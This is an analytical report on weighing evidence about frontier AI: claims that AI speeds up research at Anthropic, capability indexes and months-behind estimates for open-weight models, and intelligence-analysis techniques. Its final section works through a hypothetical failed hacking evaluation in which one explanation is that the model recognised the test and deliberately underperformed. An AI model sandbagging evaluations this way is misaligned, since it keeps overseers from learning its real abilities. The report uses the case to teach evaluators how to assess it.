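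Staff opinions are hard to trust, though they are easy to collect. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of employees about how they used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the survey alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

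The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October 2026, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Opinions can also depend on whether people have used the tool. During the biology trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

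### Grading the source and the item separately

Many intelligence services use the Admiralty Code to weigh reports from good and bad sources. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Letter | Can the source be relied on? | Number | Is the item true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
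| B | Usually | 2 | Probably |
| C | Fairly well | 3 | Possibly |
| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | No | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Unknown | 6 | Unknown |

The two ratings are separate because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and an unreliable one can be right. F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a rating, which is usual with a new source, and not that the rating is the lowest on the scale.

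To choose the letter, an analyst needs to know about the source. ICD 203 mentions the source's motivation and possible bias, and *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) also lists its access, its expertise and whether anyone has validated it. For AI, the analyst needs to answer four questions. Who made the measurement, and how accurate have they been before? What access did they have to the model, its settings and the records of its runs? What do they gain from one answer over another? Has anyone else reproduced the result? The first three answers determine the letter. The number depends mostly on the fourth and on how well the result fits what is already known.

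Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and kept the assessors blind. One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, but the funders had no authority over the design, so a B seems fair. The number applies to each claim rather than to the whole paper. The claim that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase the number of novices who finished is probably true, so it is a B2. The claim that current models would not help a novice is a B6 if the trial is the only evidence for it, because the trial did not test current models.

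A developer often knows the most about its model and has the most to gain from what people believe about it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but most readers would have taken it to mean well below two. An assessor who has only a developer's summary should grade it as weaker evidence than the data it summarises.

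### Ten reports, one source

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure for Engadget the same day. Mint also carried it, as did Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* credited it to the Washington Post, which had described an internal review. All of these reports repeat one measurement by Anthropic, though someone collecting them might think that several newsrooms and an internal review had reached the same number.

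Counting copied reports as independent evidence can cause a large error. Suppose an assessor thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a report of it is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. Ten independent reports double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 per cent. If nine of the ten are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 67 per cent.

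Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) studied how organisations pass on warnings of cyberattacks. In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, they recommend that every report indicate whether it is original or repeats an earlier one. News articles about AI seldom make this clear, so an assessor has to trace each figure back to whoever measured it.

Some sources are only partly independent. METR did its own analysis of the pace of progress at Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's data. If Anthropic had recorded the scores wrongly, METR's analysis, though careful, would probably contain the same error.

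### How much AI research can current systems do on their own?

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the tasks. AI "leads" a task at AL4, which means it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. No measured area of research had reached AL5, so the index recorded no research that Claude does entirely on its own.

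In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

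Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. The study covers only two papers, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly.

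Other evidence concerns the pace of research. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic did not report a sustained doubling of pace. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

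METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its researchers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

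Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives more details. The source is rated F, but its account of the redactions and the main estimate matches METR's own, so the rest is probably an accurate report of what METR found. According to the summary, one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

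The grades in the table are reasonable, though another assessor might place an item one step higher or lower. The evidence also includes METR's earlier judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol's research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

| Evidence | What it measures | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index: 26 per cent | Share of one company's research in which AI does most of a task under supervision | C3 |
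| OpenAI's "research intern" | Ability to do defined tasks of a few days under human direction | C3 |
| Kirgis and colleagues: both results rejected | Quality of the answer to an open-ended question | B3 |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | One model's skill compared with other models | B3 |
| Opus 5.5 system card: at least 1.5 times | Pace of progress at Anthropic | C2 |
| METR's assessment: about twice | Pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | B2 for a speed-up, B3 for its size |
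| Anthropic staff polls: about 12 times | People's impression of their own productivity | D4 |

The developers get a C because they know their systems well but chose what to measure and what to publish. METR gets a B rather than an A because it depended on Anthropic for its data and for permission to publish them. The claim of some speed-up gets a 2 because outside evidence supports it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, though it attributed this to reasoning models rather than to AI doing research.

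Most of the apparent conflicts come from treating different measures as if they were the same. OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks with a person directing it, whereas Kirgis and colleagues left agents to answer an open question on their own and asked experts to judge the answer. A system could easily pass the first test and fail the second. METR compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other models, so its judgement could be true even if all of them do a great deal of research.

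The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no human time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work.

Even 12 and 2 could both be right. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review of code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of it. Suppose that half the time a project takes is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half is waiting for reviews and experiments. The whole project then goes

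1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. That does not make the polls good evidence, but their figure does not refute METR's.

The September and November estimates of pace also overlap, since METR's range includes 1.5. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in another recent system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, this is because METR also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released.

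METR's central estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks. The published evidence is not enough to choose between these explanations.

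The sources agree about autonomy more than their headlines suggest. None of them claims that a system can take a substantial research project from question to accepted result without people. Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to claim more than they do, which makes their denials more credible, although Anthropic also has a reason to claim less, because its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's access to Anthropic's researchers therefore matters. Its staff interviewed them and learned that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions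 would soon matter more.

McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. If it agrees with METR's, it will add little evidence, because both will rest on the same internal records. We would learn more from repeating the July case studies with newer models, more papers, and judges who do not know which results came from an AI.

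## How are many results combined into one verdict, and why do verdicts differ?

In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published a table of scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent of the tasks and Kimi 40.0 per cent. On SMT 2025, a set of mathematics contest problems, Kimi was slightly ahead, with 93.1 per cent against 91.8. The table covered eight benchmarks. CAISI concluded that Kimi lagged behind the leading US models but did not give a figure for the overall gap.

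Five months later it did so for another model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek itself reported that the model matched US models that were only about two months old.

### From scores to a level

The simplest summary of a table is an average, but averages mislead when models have taken different tests. A model that skipped the hardest benchmark would look better than it is. CAISI had results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with some results missing, so it used a method inspired by item response theory. The version it chose has one equation:

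p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88 per cent if it is two units higher.

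Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so software estimates them for all the models and tasks together by finding the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. A task that strong models usually fail gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it describes each task by a single number, its difficulty.

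The equation is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The equation therefore assumes that the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI publishes θ on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On this scale 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). (The May evaluation describes 200 points as tripling the odds, which is the same scale with √10 rounded down to 3.) One unit of θ is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and

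ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

In May, GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, DeepSeek's odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that DeepSeek solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 per cent of the time, and on one that DeepSeek solves nine times in ten, over 99 per cent. The same 460 points therefore produce a gap in success rates of 51 percentage points on the hard task and 9 on the easy one.

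Each level has a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 40 points either way, so the ratio of odds could be anywhere from 11 to 18.

These are the May scores, in per cent, for three of the models:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
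| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

The odds ratios calculated from these averages are much lower than 14. GPT-5.5's odds are about 5 times DeepSeek's on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified and equal on PUMaC. This is partly because very easy and very hard tasks reduce the gap between the averages. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which DeepSeek solves 99, 50 and 1 per cent of the time, for an average of 50. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9, 93 and 12 per cent of the time. Its average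 would be 69 per cent, which gives only about twice DeepSeek's odds.

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 34 points on one software benchmark, PortBench, but by only 7 on the other, SWE-bench Verified, which is public. Dilution probably does not explain the difference. Either DeepSeek is much closer to the frontier at some kinds of programming than at others, or its SWE-bench Verified score is too high. In both cases, the equation assumes a uniform advantage where there isn't one, and 460 points is an average of large and small gaps.

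### From a level to months

To express a model's capability level as a lag in months, an assessor finds when the best models were at that level and counts forward to the model's release. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. If the best models rose from around 800 points to 1260 in that time, they gained nearly 60 points a month, and the 28-point margin on DeepSeek's level corresponds to about two weeks either way.

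The rule for choosing the date can matter more than that. Frontier models arrive every few months, and a lagging model usually falls between two of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, provides an example. Its equation is similar to CAISI's, but it treats each benchmark as a single item and adds a slope:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The units are arbitrary. In one edition of its table, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

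In a later edition, Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6. That is above GPT-5, released in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was released that November and scored 153.5. Kimi's lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5, five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, and about seven months if measured from the date when a straight line between those two models' scores reaches 151.6.

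Kimi's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The lower end is below GPT-5's score, and the upper end is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi. Most of the recent models in the table have intervals that stretch much further up than down, which suggests that they share much of their uncertainty. If so, the order of the models is more certain than the intervals make it look.

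Revisions also change the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between the two editions, although the model had not changed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points and eight and a half months apart, so one point corresponds to roughly a month. The revision alone therefore cut DeepSeek-V3.2's lag by about two months.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models seem inconsistent. Since January 2026, these models have been four months behind the frontier on average, but the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures could be right if the lag is measured on release days and the gap is averaged over all the days in between, because a lag is shortest on the day the lagging model appears and grows until the next one comes out. The frontier may also have moved faster in 2026 than it did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

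### Why estimates of the lag differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only cybersecurity. It compares DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models, which people can use only through their developers.

| Estimate by | Models behind | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
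| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
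| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |

Epoch's two averages do not conflict, because they cover different periods and different groups of models. The groups overlap, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight American model and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a closed Chinese one. The seven-month average also includes a period when Chinese models were 14 months behind.

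DeepSeek, CAISI and UK AISI all assessed the same model, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Most of the difference between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from the choice of tests. CAISI names three benchmarks on which the model did worse and which DeepSeek's technical report did not include: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On these three, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 41 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 56. On the other six benchmarks in CAISI's table, DeepSeek averages 87.8 per cent and Opus 87.2, which matches DeepSeek's claim of parity. DeepSeek and CAISI would largely agree if they settled whether the verdict should include the three tests missing from DeepSeek's report.

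PortBench is private and ARC-AGI-2's dataset is semi-private, so a few outside parties may have seen its tasks. DeepSeek's weaker results on these two are consistent with contamination of the public benchmarks. But CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 describes CTF-Archive as public, and Opus 4.6 leads by 14 points there, nearly as much as its 16 and 17 points on the other two. DeepSeek may instead be worse at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles. The evidence is not strong, because CAISI ran only some of the cyber tasks on DeepSeek and estimated the overall score from those.

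Weighting also affects the verdict. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains and, within a domain, to each benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the table's nine benchmarks in its domain, so it counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 14 percentage points in a plain average of the nine benchmarks, but by 20 in an average of the five domains. Measurement can't show which average is correct, because choosing weights means judging how much each ability matters.

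The kind of task changes the result even when one institution does all the testing. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, which test single skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when new. So DeepSeek's lag on that test must be more than seven months, close to CAISI's overall figure. UK AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and because it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Similarly, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but as good at cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

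Differences in settings probably explain less. UK AISI allowed five attempts per narrow task, each with 2.5 million tokens. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

Every lag also depends on which models count as the frontier. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a review published in June, gives the same range of four to seven months, but only for the core tasks the model can do. It also counts from public release and leaves out Anthropic's Mythos models. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with two closed models, one of them Mythos Preview, so leaving it out shortens the lag. Leaving out any stronger model that a US company has built but not released would also shorten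 it.

These estimates also go out of date within months. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in September 2026 Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. By late November, with tighter US controls on chip access, the gap could grow to nine months. The same article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

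Some verdicts give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* relayed an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, and Anthropic's model had scored 83.4. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek gave 3 per cent fewer correct answers and made 14 per cent more mistakes. Both figures are consistent with a lag of several months. To convert the score into months, an analyst would need to find out when the best US model first reached 81.1.

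### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because CAISI wrote the benchmark, keeps the tasks private and had not yet published the detailed description it promised. Secrecy protects the test from contamination, but a faulty answer key or an unfair task could go unnoticed. The verdict does not depend much on PortBench, since without it GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek in the average of the five domains falls from 20 points to 17. The tasks in ARC-AGI-2 come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of CAISI.

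CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, so it cannot have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. That is an advantage over a developer's report, whose writers can choose what to include after seeing the scores. The set of benchmarks could still have been lopsided when CAISI committed to it.

CAISI also ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced its published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The match is only weak evidence about the harness for the hacking and programming tasks, where DeepSeek did worst. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits. If those choices lower some models' scores more than others, they also change the gaps between models. CAISI later found that even in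 mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

The cost comparison is harder to defend. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability, but compared it with only one, GPT-5.4 mini. That was the only US model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

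CAISI left out the expensive models, which removed the comparisons in which DeepSeek would have looked best. UK AISI compared DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.5, which had done about as well on the narrow cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices, a ratio of about 45 to 1. CAISI's comparison can still help a buyer who wants to know whether a cheap US model would do as well, but it cannot support a general claim about models of similar capability.

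The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows that the gap has stayed roughly constant.

### The missing unit

The same progress could appear as a constant gap on one chart and a widening gap on the other. Suppose all the tasks in a test are equally hard. At first the leader solves 60 per cent of them and its rival 50 per cent. Later they solve 95 and 85 per cent. The gap is 10 percentage points both times, but on CAISI's scale it grows from about 70 points to about 210, because the odds of success rise steeply as a score approaches 100 per cent. The indexes also use different tests, which may account for some of the disagreement.

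To decide which chart is right, an assessor would need to know how much capability one point represents, and nobody has a unit for general capability. Test scores can rank models, but they do not show whether the gap between the third-best model and the second is as large as the gap between the second and the best.

Item response theory does not fully solve this, because much of the spacing between models comes from the choice of curve. The logistic function makes rises from 27 to 50 per cent, from 50 to 73, and from 73 to 88 all equal. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

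Within the one-parameter model, CAISI's points have a definite meaning as odds of success on tasks like the ones tested. But they measure only success on test tasks, and a programmer with a thousand times the odds of passing an exam isn't a thousand times as good at the job. ECI points lack even this meaning, because each benchmark has its own slope, so a one-point gain raises the odds by more on some benchmarks than on others.

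Time horizons look more natural, since hours are a real unit. METR estimates a model's horizon, h, with a curve of the same kind:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and β is a slope. The model's ability, the quantity that was θ in CAISI's equation, is here the logarithm of its horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its logarithm to base 2 goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. A chart of hours curves steeply upwards and a chart of logarithms is a straight line, although every number in one can be calculated from the other. So a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve of time horizons are not evidence for rival views of AI progress.

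The choice of scale greatly affects how progress looks. METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step was 5.4 points, compared with about 24 points from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept the comparison in hours as a description of progress, but they would be relying only on intuition about what "more capable" means, and people's intuitions about AI differ.

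The tests also change with the models. Researchers write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the time, and after 2024 many of these tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, an index can rise faster even if progress has not sped up. An equation with a separate slope for each benchmark can correct for this, but only if the same type of curve fits every benchmark. Time horizons could have the same problem, because METR's short and long tasks come from different collections. Two measures that both show an acceleration in 2024 may share this flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems.

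Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem. Stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the order of the models, so it does not change the date on which the frontier first passed a given level. "Eight months behind" is therefore better founded than "460 points behind". This advantage disappears if the assessor reads the date off a fitted straight line, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The lag still depends on the tests and their weights, because a different mix can change the order of the models.

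### Uses of a single number

A single score is enough to rank models that are far apart. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, and no plausible reweighting of the nine benchmarks would reverse their order, since DeepSeek did not score higher on any of them. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 points, plus or minus 46, so its rank relative to DeepSeek is uncertain.

A lag in months also helps with planning. UK AISI treats it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities appear in open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. A range of four to seven months is more useful here than a single figure because a cautious defender can plan for four. Future lags may differ, and UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps at the frontier.

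How narrow the range needs to be depends on the decision. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. If the answer were three months, every independent estimate in the table above would support the same policy. If it were six months, the estimates would support different policies, and officials would have to decide which abilities they cared about.

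Individual results are more informative about particular dangers than the index is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, a wide interval for overall cyber ability because the estimate comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on that benchmark, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But none of its attempts achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

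## Do the techniques of intelligence analysis improve judgement?

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for catching their own mistakes. For decades these techniques were optional, but in the United States the intelligence reform act of 2004 made them compulsory. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is the official guide to them.

Many analysts still don't use the techniques. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a doctoral dissertation, reports a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third of whom had never used them. In the survey, analysts who had trained in the techniques and thought them valuable used them more. Time pressure made no significant difference, although analysts often complain that the techniques take too long.

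### The main techniques

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what must be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask what supports each assumption and how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce describe a CIA paper in which analysts checked four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. The analysts also asked whether each assumption had once been true but no longer was. AI assessors need to ask this more than most, because an assumption such as "nobody has a better harness than ours" may become false within months.

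In devil's advocacy, one person is assigned to argue against the team's conclusion, whether or not they believe the argument. If the team has concluded that a model cannot help an attacker, the advocate must make the strongest case that it could.

In red-team analysis, analysts put themselves in an opponent's position and work out what the opponent would do. An AI assessor might ask how a criminal with $10,000 and access to the model would plan an attack. AI developers use "red teaming" differently, to mean attacking a model to make it misbehave.

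Indicators are observable events that analysts choose in advance and check regularly. For example, a team worried about hacking by open-weight models might watch for the first such model to complete a simulated attack in most of its runs. Choosing the events early makes it harder to explain them away when they happen.

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer devised at the CIA, is the most elaborate and most tested of these techniques. Analysts list rival explanations across the top of a table and evidence down the side, then look for evidence that counts against each explanation.

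### A failed test, step by step

Suppose a developer decides to treat a new model as dangerous if it solves at least 10 of 20 hacking tasks, and it solves one. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out fully, for example because they gave the model the wrong tools. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, or the test may have rejected correct answers.

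Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends that analysts with different perspectives draw up the list of explanations together. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and analysts using the method cannot pick an explanation that nobody has listed. The explanations should also exclude one another, so each of the four here proposes a different main cause of the failure.

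Next, the analysts list the evidence and rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). They finish one row before starting the next, which is meant to stop them from building a case for a favourite. With invented evidence, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Lacks the ability | Poorly elicited | Held back | Broken test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
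| The model solved 1 task of 20 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Four times the token budget did not raise its score | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A human expert solved 18 of the tasks in the same environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| The model did well on a public test of similar difficulty | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| In some runs the model wrote that this was probably a test | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

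The first row fits every explanation equally well, so the analysts drop it. The expert's success best distinguishes between the explanations, because it nearly rules out a broken test. The budget result is only weak evidence against poor elicitation, since a missing tool would also keep the score flat. The public test is only weak evidence against a lack of ability, since its answers may have been in the training data.

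The analysts then add up the negative ratings and ignore the positive ones. They rank the explanation with the total closest to zero as the most likely, in this case that the model held back. In the remaining steps, they check whether the conclusion would still hold if they interpreted the key evidence differently, report it, and name indicators to watch.

The conclusion that the model is hiding its ability is alarming, and the evidence for it is thin. Such a model could produce almost any result, so hardly any evidence is inconsistent with this explanation, and a method that counts only inconsistencies favours it.

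### The same evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule starts with a probability for each explanation. The analyst multiplies it by how probable each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true, then divides by the total for all the explanations so that the results add up to 100 per cent:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / Σ P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ)

H is an explanation and E is the evidence. All four explanations account for the failure, so the starting probabilities already include it. The figures below are again invented, and the calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under any one explanation.

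| | Lacks the ability | Poorly elicited | Held back | Broken test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of no gain from a larger budget | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the expert solves 18 tasks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
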